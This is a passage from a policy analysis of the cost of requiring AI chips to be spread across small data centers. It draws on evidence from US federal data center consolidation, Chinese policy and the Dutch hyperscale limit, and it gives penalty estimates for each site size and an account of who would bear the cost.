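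The agencies that closed the most sites did not save the most money. The table compares all closures up to August 2018 with the savings agencies reported for fiscal years 2016 to 2018.

| Agency | Data centers closed | Reported savings |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 2,253 | $26 million |
| Treasury | 1,719 | $52 million |
| Defense | 1,028 | $205 million |
| Commerce | 106 | $1,115 million |
| All 24 agencies | 6,250 | $1,944 million |

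Some closures came before 2016, so the two columns don't match exactly. But even over the longer period from 2012 to 2018, the Department of Agriculture reported saving only $51.8 million, or about $23,000 for each site it closed.

OMB eventually removed server closets from the program. In the memorandum making that change, *Update to Data Center Optimization Initiative (DCOI)*, Kent (2019) wrote that agencies had seen "little real savings" from consolidating closets. The work usually cost a lot, and moving servers away from their users could reduce performance. The greatest gains had come from larger, dedicated data centers.

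This fits the estimate that a 20-kilowatt site costs little to staff if it uses an existing building. A closet shares its building's power, cooling and technicians, so closing it saves little money. But the closets held ordinary servers, so the comparison doesn't measure how much output AI chips lose when they run the largest models in small groups.

### How agencies counted the savings

The agencies reported $6.6 billion in cost savings and avoidances for fiscal years 2012 to 2021, according to GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2023). GAO did not independently validate the figures. Savings are reductions below the spending an agency had projected, and avoidances are actions that lower future costs. Both depend on a guess about what the agency would otherwise have spent.

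Most of the early savings reported from consolidating federal data centers were estimates. GAO's *Data Center Consolidation* (2014) put savings and avoided costs across 19 agencies at $1.1 billion for 2011 to 2013. Only three agencies calculated actual changes in budgets or contracts, and they accounted for $75 million, less than 7% of the total. The other 16 made estimates, often because they had no electricity meters for their server rooms or their accounts did not show the cost of each site.

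The Treasury reported $578 million, about half of the total. It counted the fall in the share of its technology budget spent on infrastructure as savings. GAO explains that the figure covers networks and employees' computers as well as servers, so it is weak evidence of the effect of merging data centers.

Several departments later lowered their savings estimates. The Department of Agriculture had expected to save $244 million by 2015, more than four times what it eventually reported through 2018. Its estimate was too high because its cost model did not properly account for expenses such as moving equipment between buildings. The Department of the Interior lowered its estimate from $84 million to $19 million. The Department of Defense switched to counting real cuts in its budget requests, and its savings fell to about 38% of the earlier estimate.

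A dispersal rule would also require owners to take chips out of existing campuses and install them elsewhere. They would pay for this move once, in addition to the higher yearly cost of small sites. The federal experience suggests that planners can easily underestimate moving costs.

### Larger sites or fewer idle servers

Federal agencies wasted much more by leaving servers idle than by using small sites. In 2009 OMB reported that the agencies' roughly 150,000 servers were in use as little as 5% of the time. If all of them had been that idle, they would have done the work of 7,500 fully busy servers. At 60% use, the low end of OMB's target, 12,500 servers could have done the same work, and agencies could have switched off the other 92% without changing the size of any building.

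The main tool for this was virtualization, which lets several separate systems share one physical server. The State Department attributed $9.2 million of its $10.8 million in early savings to virtualization. The Defense Department reported saving $67 million over three years by closing facilities, which reduced staff and building costs, and $69 million in 2013 alone through efficiencies that included virtualization. Most agencies retired servers, merged rooms, moved work to cloud companies and virtualized systems at the same time, so nobody can separate the effect of larger sites from the effects of the other changes.

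Later figures suggest that much of the savings did not come directly from closures. By August 2022, agencies had reported $334 million in savings for that fiscal year. About $203 million (61%) came from agencies that had not yet closed any data centers that year, including $144 million from the Social Security Administration. Some of these savings may have come from sites closed in earlier years, but part of the savings the Social Security Administration had planned for the previous year depended on a cloud project.

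OMB wanted agencies to cut the cost of their data centers by 25%, which it estimated at $2.74 billion for 2016 to 2018. On that basis, the $1.94 billion in savings that agencies had reported by August 2018 was roughly 18% of the cost. Excluding the Department of Commerce, which reported nearly 12 times its target, agencies saved about 8%.

If size explained the whole 18% saving, splitting the sites again would raise costs by 22%. The effect of size was probably much smaller, since the saving also includes the effects of virtualization and cloud services. But 22% is not a firm upper limit, because agencies merged only some of their sites. The percentage would also be lower for AI sites, even with identical buildings, because chips make up more of their cost. A company that already keeps its chips busy also has no idle servers to retire.

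### China's policy against small data centers

China's government has also tried to replace small data centers with larger ones. A national plan called for upgrading old, scattered sites and for moving and merging small ones to save energy, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese government calls for 200 exaflops of data center compute by 2023*. The plan still allowed small "edge" sites in cities, close to users who need very fast responses.

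More recently, China's government banned small computing projects funded by local authorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*. New facilities must also meet minimum levels of use and show that they have contracts with buyers. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is exploring a national cloud service that would sell spare computing from scattered sites, although the sites' different hardware makes that difficult. Such a service could use idle chips without moving them, much as an owner of many small sites can send requests to whichever site has room.

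The Chinese government aimed to bring the average PUE of the country's data centers below 1.5 by 2025, according to Xinhua's *China sets green targets for data centers* (2024). It has also called for layouts that use 60% of a site's power capacity, according to the Uptime Institute (2025).

How fully a site is used affects its cost far more than its PUE does. At American prices, a PUE of 1.5 instead of 1.14 adds about 2.2% to the yearly cost of an AI site. The building, substation and fiber cost about $1.8 million a year per megawatt of capacity, so an owner who fills 30% of a site pays $6 million a year for each megawatt in use, compared with $3 million at 60%. The $3 million difference is about 35% of the baseline cost.

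A policy that closed half-empty small sites and filled large ones could therefore save a lot of money even if size had no effect. Nobody seems to have published PUE or utilization for Chinese data centers by size from before and after the mergers, so the policy is evidence only of what officials expected.

### The Dutch limit on very large sites

Since February 2022, the Netherlands has blocked new data centers that have both more than 10 hectares of built floor area and a grid connection of 70 megawatts or more. The first ban was temporary, and a permanent rule took effect in January 2024. The housing minister described both measures in written answers to two members of parliament (Kostić, Teunissen and Boekholt-O’Sullivan, 2026, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*).

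The rule does not apply in parts of two municipalities, Het Hogeland in the province of Groningen and Hollands Kroon in North Holland. Both are at the edge of the country and have access to renewable power, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Dutch government won't sell Zeewolde land to Meta*. Elsewhere, a group of buildings counts as one data center if it works as a single unit, according to the law firm CMS's *Netherlands prohibits creating hyperscale data centres until national guidelines are passed*.

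Builders have responded in several ways, but the rule isn't clearly the cause of any of them:

- Stopping: Meta dropped its plan for a huge data center at Zeewolde, in the province of Flevoland. Public criticism of that project had led to the rule in the first place, and the government also refused to sell Meta land there, so the company might have given up without a national limit.
- Moving: six more data centers are under construction in the Wieringermeer polder, in one of the exempt areas, according to Dutch News' *Massive Amsterdam Microsoft data centre gets green light* (2026). Ten were already there, so the area would probably have attracted builders anyway.
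- Shrinking: Techzine's *Seven new hyperscale data centers to be built in the Netherlands* describes new sites of up to 10 hectares and up to 70 megawatts. That could mean that builders chose sizes just within the limit, but the article doesn't show that they had planned anything bigger.

The most disputed project is a group of three 85-meter towers in Amsterdam that Microsoft will use. Each has a 33-megawatt connection, for a total of 99 megawatts, according to the minister. In January 2026, the Tweede Kamer's debate record *Vragen Grinwis* shows, member of parliament Pieter Grinwis called the division into three a trick to avoid the national ban. The minister at the time replied that the developer had applied for its building permit in December 2019, more than two years before the ban. The ban therefore can't explain why the project has three towers.

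The towers would have escaped the ban even without the early permit. NL Times gives their surface area as 2.3 hectares, less than a quarter of the 10-hectare limit. At the same density, a building just under the limit could have a connection of about 430 megawatts. Grinwis suggested changing the "and" in the definition to "or", so that 70 megawatts alone would trigger the ban. A dispersal rule with a similar loophole would cost builders very little, because they could keep large sites by adding floors or using denser racks.

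Existing permits and contracts can also delay the effect of a limit for years. The Amsterdam developer received environmental permits only in 2025, but the government still applied the old rules to the project. The minister said in the debate that withdrawing a permit could require the government to pay compensation. If a dispersal rule exempted existing campuses in the same way, owners would face no penalty until they replaced those campuses.

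No published study seems to have measured how the Dutch limit affected costs. Construction estimates suggest the effect would be small. If savings from size stop at 45 megawatts, a 70-megawatt cap adds nothing to construction cost per megawatt. If the savings continue up to a gigawatt, the cap adds 4–5% to the yearly cost of an AI site. Researchers would struggle to detect an increase that small, since construction prices within a single city can differ by 26%. Studying the limit also wouldn't show how much 1-megawatt or 20-kilowatt sites cost, because it allows much larger ones.

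The Dutch experience weakens the argument that small sites open sooner. Where the grid is full, new commercial data centers of any size get no priority for connections. A representative of Dutch data center companies told Dutch News that large American projects had left hardly any capacity for local ones.

The new American electricity rules for very large customers may provide a better test. If many developers request connections just below the states' thresholds, that would suggest they expect building a smaller site to cost less than accepting the extra terms. The rules are too new to show whether this is happening.

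## The total yearly penalty at each site size

Splitting a gigawatt of AI chips into 20-megawatt sites probably raises the yearly cost of useful computing by about 2%, and splitting it into 1-megawatt sites by about 12%. At 20 kilowatts per site, the penalty is about 12% for users of small models and about 60% for users of the largest ones.

### The formula and the results

The dispersal penalty compares the cost of one unit of useful work at two sites with the same chips:

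penalty = (*C* / *W*) ÷ (*C*₀ / *W*₀) − 1

Here *C* is the yearly cost per megawatt of IT load at the small site, and *W* is the useful work each megawatt does in a year. *C*₀ and *W*₀ are the same quantities at the 1-gigawatt baseline site, where *C*₀ is $8.5 million and *W*₀ is set to 1. A site that costs 10% more per megawatt and does 5% less work has a penalty of 1.10 / 0.95 − 1, or 15.8%. This is slightly more than the sum of the two percentages because the owner also spreads the extra cost over less work.

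The table gives each part of the penalty in the central case, followed by the total and a range.

| Site size | Construction | Electricity | Staff and maintenance | Extra cost from lost work | Central penalty | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | about 0% | 0–4% |
| 20 megawatts | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 2% | 1–11% |
| 5 megawatts | 3.5% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 7% | 2–18% |
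| 1 megawatt | 6.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 12% | 4–37% |
| 20 kilowatts | 0% | 8.0% | 4% | 45% | about 60% | 8–220% |

In the central case, an owner with a gigawatt of chips faces a penalty of about $180 million a year at 20-megawatt sites and about $1 billion a year at 1-megawatt sites. This case assumes that the owner keeps all its chips, that its sites can share work, that 1- and 5-megawatt sites share repair crews, and that construction savings stop at 45 megawatts. It leaves out the gains that some small sites get from opening early, reusing a building or doing without generators.

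The near-zero result at 100 megawatts agrees with the judgment of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who modeled a site of that size. They note that some costs, such as substations, rise in steps or favor large sites, but are usually small compared with total spending.

The penalty in the 20-kilowatt row depends mainly on which model the chips run. For the largest models, lower output per chip makes each unit of work cost 15–80% more at this size, and the central case uses 45%. A model that fits on one chip avoids this extra cost, which leaves a penalty of 12%. The construction figure is zero because it assumes the owner uses an existing room that costs as much per kilowatt as space on a gigawatt campus. Renting space at the rates JLL reports for the smallest leases would add about 21% of the baseline cost. The top of the range assumes that rent, a PUE of 2, the largest loss of output per chip,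 and a ban on sharing work.

### The 1-megawatt and 20-megawatt sites in full

The next table lists the inputs for the two site sizes that a dispersal rule seems most likely to affect differently. Each cell gives the low, central and high values, in that order.

| Input | 20 megawatts | 1 megawatt | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction premium | 3%, 7%, 37% | 18%, 36%, 74% | Based on reported prices by size; where the savings stop is assumed |
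| PUE | 1.14, 1.20, 1.30 | 1.20, 1.30, 1.60 | Assumed for new sites; 1.60 is close to the average that small European sites report |
| Price per kilowatt-hour | 8.34, 8.34, 9.5 cents | 8.34, 10.5, 12.8 cents | 8.34 and 12.8 are American averages; the others are assumed |
| Staff and maintenance, as a share of the baseline | 0.3%, 0.3%, 1.7% | 0.7%, 1.5%, 11.1% | Crews and wages are assumed; 1.7% uses Virginia's ratio of workers to megawatts |
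| Extra cost from lost work | 0%, 0.2%, 0.7% | 0%, 1.0%, 3.6% | Calculated from assumed patterns of demand |

The low construction premium is half the central one because half of the price difference between small and large sites may come from the size of their owners rather than the size of the sites. The high premium assumes that the savings from building larger sites continue up to a gigawatt. At 1 megawatt, the low staffing figure assumes that maintenance costs no more per megawatt than at a large site, and the high one includes the cost of a guard and a technician at all hours. The high figures for lost work assume that sites can't share work but that many users share each server.

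The other two large sizes follow the same pattern. At 5 megawatts, PUE ranges from 1.17 to 1.47 and the electricity price from 8.34 to 11 cents. At 100 megawatts, the high case combines continued construction savings with a PUE of 1.2 and a ban on sharing work.

Here is the central calculation in dollars per megawatt per year.

| Step | 20 megawatts | 1 megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline cost | $8,500,000 | $8,500,000 |
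| Extra construction cost | $105,000 | $555,000 |
| Extra electricity cost | $31,000 | $258,000 |
| Extra staff and maintenance | $27,000 | $130,000 |
| Total cost, *C* | $8,663,000 | $9,443,000 |
| Useful work, *W* | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| Cost per unit of work, *C* / *W* | $8,680,000 | $9,538,000 |
| Penalty | 2.1% | 12.2% |

The decimals make the result look more exact than it is. The weakest inputs at 1 megawatt are the construction premium, which lies at the edge of the price data, and the cost of shared staff. The PUE of 1.30 may also be slightly too low. Dietrich and Donnellan found in the Uptime Institute's survey data that only about a third of North American and European data centers up to ten years old had a PUE below 1.3. A PUE of 1.40 would add 0.8 percentage points to the penalty.

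### Costs that are easy to count twice

A site's electricity bill is proportional to its PUE multiplied by the electricity price, so raising both adds more than the sum of the separate increases. At 1 megawatt, raising the PUE from 1.14 to 1.30 at the baseline price adds $83,000 a year, and raising the price from 8.34 to 10.5 cents at the baseline PUE adds $153,000. Together they add $258,000, which is $22,000 more than the sum, because the site also pays the higher price for its additional electricity. The gap is wider in the high case, where the two changes add 2.8% and 3.7% separately but 8.0% together. Calculating the PUE cost at 10.5 cents and then the price increase on all the site's electricity would count the $22,000 twice.

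The electricity estimate already covers the poor efficiency of lightly loaded spare equipment, and the construction premium covers buying it. The shared-staff figure includes the work lost while servers wait for repairs, so *W* excludes that lost work. Rent needs the most care because a tenant's rent pays for the building, its spare generators and usually some of its staff, so it has to replace those items in the calculation.

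### What changes the result most

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest of the central case.

| Change | Penalty at 20 megawatts | Penalty at 1 megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 12% |
| Chips last three years | 1.5% | 8% |
| Chips last seven years | 2.5% | 15% |
| Construction savings continue up to a gigawatt | 7.6% | 19% |
| More staff on site | 3.5% | 22% |
| No shared work, many users per server | 2.6% | 15% |
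| No shared work, each job fills a server | 5.9% | 34% |
| Owner loses a 6% sales-tax exemption | 6.2% | 16% |

In the staffing row, the 20-megawatt site employs as many people per megawatt as the average Virginia building, and the 1-megawatt site keeps a guard and a technician on duty around the clock. A rule that required this round-the-clock crew and banned shared work would raise the 1-megawatt penalty to 46% for users whose jobs fill whole servers. The wording of a dispersal rule could therefore affect the penalty more than any uncertainty about construction prices. At 20 megawatts, the penalty depends more on the size at which construction savings stop than on either staffing or shared work.

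The tax row uses Virginia's rules. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that losing typical state tax incentives would cost a 100-megawatt site $338 million over its life. Spread over 12 years at their 6% cost of capital, that cost equals 4.7% of the baseline, close to the 4% from Virginia's sales tax. The lost incentives would be a transfer from owners to state governments.

The chip-lifetime rows use Epoch AI's totals for a gigawatt site, which are about $13 billion a year if equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Both lifetimes are plausible. A third of the operators in Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026) typically replace their servers every three years, although most of those servers are probably not AI systems. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume four years for AI chips. In support of the longer lifetime, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA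 Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that even Nvidia's six-year-old A100 chip cost more to rent than at the start of 2026.

### Why cheaper chips raise the percentage

A small site's extra building, electricity and staff costs are about the same whatever the chips cost. At 1 megawatt, they come to $0.94 million a year, which is 7% of a $13 million baseline but 13% of a $7 million one. Lost work adds a further percentage in both cases.

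An agreement that banned large training runs could lower the baseline in two ways. Owners would have less reason to replace working chips, so each chip's price would be spread over more years. Chipmakers might also have to cut their prices, which they could afford to do. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives Bernstein's estimate that Nvidia's gross profit makes up about 29% of total spending on AI data centers, while its chips make up 39% of up-front spending.

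If Nvidia gave up all of that profit, which is an extreme case, the up-front investment of $38 million per megawatt would fall by about $11 million. The baseline cost would fall by $2.6 million a year, to $5.9 million. The penalty at 1 megawatt would rise from 12% to 17%, but the user would pay $6.9 million per unit of work, compared with $9.5 million in the central case.

Weaker demand would probably also lower the prices of generators and electricians' work, which would shrink the $0.94 million. If an agreement instead made chips scarce, chip prices would rise, and the percentage would fall even though users paid more. The extra dollars per megawatt are a more stable measure than the percentage for policymakers comparing caps.

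### The one-off cost of leaving large sites

All these figures compare building a large site with building small ones. An owner splitting up an existing large site would also have to move its chips and might abandon much of the building.

*The economics behind data center growth* (2025), by the consulting firm Charles River Associates (CRA), puts the capital cost of a hyperscale data center at about $12 million per megawatt, the same figure used in the construction estimates. With a 15-year life and a 10% cost of capital, the owner of a three-year-old building still has about $10.6 million per megawatt to recover. If the owner left that building empty and used another instead, the empty one would cost $1.56 million per megawatt a year for the next 12 years, or 18% of the baseline. That is more than the central estimate of the total penalty at 1 megawatt.

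If the rule counts only AI chips, a gigawatt campus could avoid much of the loss by keeping AI chips up to the cap and renting the remaining space to companies with ordinary servers. CBRE's *State of the Market* reports that only 1.4% of capacity in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, and that occupied capacity grew by 1,456 megawatts in those six months. At that rate, 10 gigawatts of emptied buildings would take almost three and a half years to fill. It would probably take longer, because much of the recent demand came from AI companies. Dense AI campuses in remote places might also find few other tenants.

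According to Epoch AI, AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide. If a rule emptied 20 gigawatts of three-year-old buildings and the owners recovered nothing, they would lose about $210 billion. This potential loss grows as companies build larger sites. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

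Moving the chips is cheaper than abandoning the buildings. No good public figure exists for the cost of moving AI racks, but if packing, transport, reinstallation and breakage came to 2% of the equipment's price, the move would cost about $480,000 per megawatt. Spread over five remaining years of use, that is 1.5% of the baseline a year.

Delay would cost much more. Leaving servers and network equipment idle for six months wastes $2.9 million per megawatt, about three years of the extra costs at a 1-megawatt site. Moving into existing buildings would not always prevent a delay, because converting an air-cooled data center to liquid cooling can postpone its opening by more than six months, according to CBRE.

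The cost of idle chips also affects which power supply an owner should choose. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compared grid connections, gas generators, and two kinds of solar plant with batteries. The better solar design was rarely the cheapest per kilowatt-hour. Including the value of the computing lost during construction made it the cheapest option in 85% of American locations, or 55% if gas generators could be ready sooner.

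Fast power of this kind is expensive. The average savings Newkirk and colleagues report between the two solar designs imply that power from the better one costs roughly 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, almost five times the baseline price. That would raise the yearly cost of an AI site by about a quarter, which an owner with idle chips might accept for a while.

A long transition would remove most of the moving cost. If existing campuses could stay open for six years, owners would put replacement chips in new small sites and let the old chips wear out where they are. Owners would then have $6.8 million per megawatt left to recover on the three-year-old building, instead of $10.6 million.

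### Who would pay

Cloud customers rent chips by the hour, and while computing is scarce, the price depends more on what they will pay than on what the chips cost to run. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model implies that a fully running site earns about $24 million per megawatt a year. The central penalty at 1 megawatt is about $1 million a year, so passing it on in full would raise prices by about 4%, though cloud companies might absorb some of it. If competition later pushed prices down toward costs, customers would pay the whole penalty, and the increase would be closer to 12%.

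Cloud customers have recently faced larger increases than that. Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, raised its prices for four Nvidia models by 17–21% on October 1, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The hourly price of an H100 rose from $3.85 to $4.50.

Firms with their own chips would pay the penalty directly, but only if they have more chips at one site than the cap allows. A 1-megawatt cap would not apply to a company with 500 H100s in a rented room, unless the rule counted all the AI chips in the building. The company could still pay more for space and technicians if larger companies started competing for small sites. CBRE's *State of the Market* for the second half of 2025 gives an average rent of $196 per kilowatt a month for 250–500 kilowatts, or about $2.4 million per megawatt a year. Over the next six months, rents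 rose by 4.3% at that size and by 7.9% for spaces of 500 kilowatts to 3 megawatts, which suggests that small sites were becoming scarce even without a dispersal rule.

Tenants with irregular work may also pay for power they don't use. CBRE reports that landlords increasingly charge for at least 60–85% of the power a tenant reserves. Under a 60% minimum, a firm whose servers draw 30% of their rated power would pay for twice the electricity it used. At the central PUE and price for a 1-megawatt site, the unused half would cost about $360,000 a year, or 4.2% of the baseline.

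Universities with a server or two in an existing room already bear the costs of a 20-kilowatt site, so a cap would not raise them. A cap could affect universities that rent computing from a large cloud site or share a research computer of several megawatts. Those on fixed grants would mostly get less computing for the same money, about 11% less with a 12% penalty and 38% less with a 60% penalty. Splitting a shared research computer would also slow simulations whose parts constantly exchange data, which the table doesn't include.

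Shareholders and lenders would bear most of the cost of abandoned buildings unless governments compensated them. Owners can't easily recover the money by raising prices, because competitors without an abandoned site would charge less. Investors have already lent large sums against single campuses. CBRE mentions $5.7 billion of bonds for a 430-megawatt site in Indiana, or about $13 million per megawatt.

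### Comparison with the falling price of computing

Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. The chip cost of a fixed amount of computing has therefore fallen by about a third a year. At that rate, the decline offsets a 2% penalty in three weeks, a 12% penalty in about three and a half months, and a 60% penalty in 14 months.

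These times are a little too short, because chips and network equipment make up only about two-thirds of the yearly cost. If the cost of everything else per unit of work stayed the same, the total would fall by about 22% a year, and offsetting the 12% penalty would take five and a half months. The true time is probably in between, because newer chips also do more work with each megawatt of building and electricity. A user in a 1-megawatt site would then pay about what a user in a gigawatt site had paid four or five months earlier. This delay would last as long as the rule did, but it would not grow.

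The price of using AI falls even faster than the price of chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year for leading models. A 12% penalty would cancel less than a month of that decline. But part of the decline comes from better models and software, and an agreement that restricted training could slow improvements in both.

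Chip prices don't fall steadily. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Asianet Newsable reported that in 2026 the price of renting an H200 rose by 160% and the price of renting an H100 rose by 35%. A dispersal rule that began during such a shortage would add to users' already rising costs.
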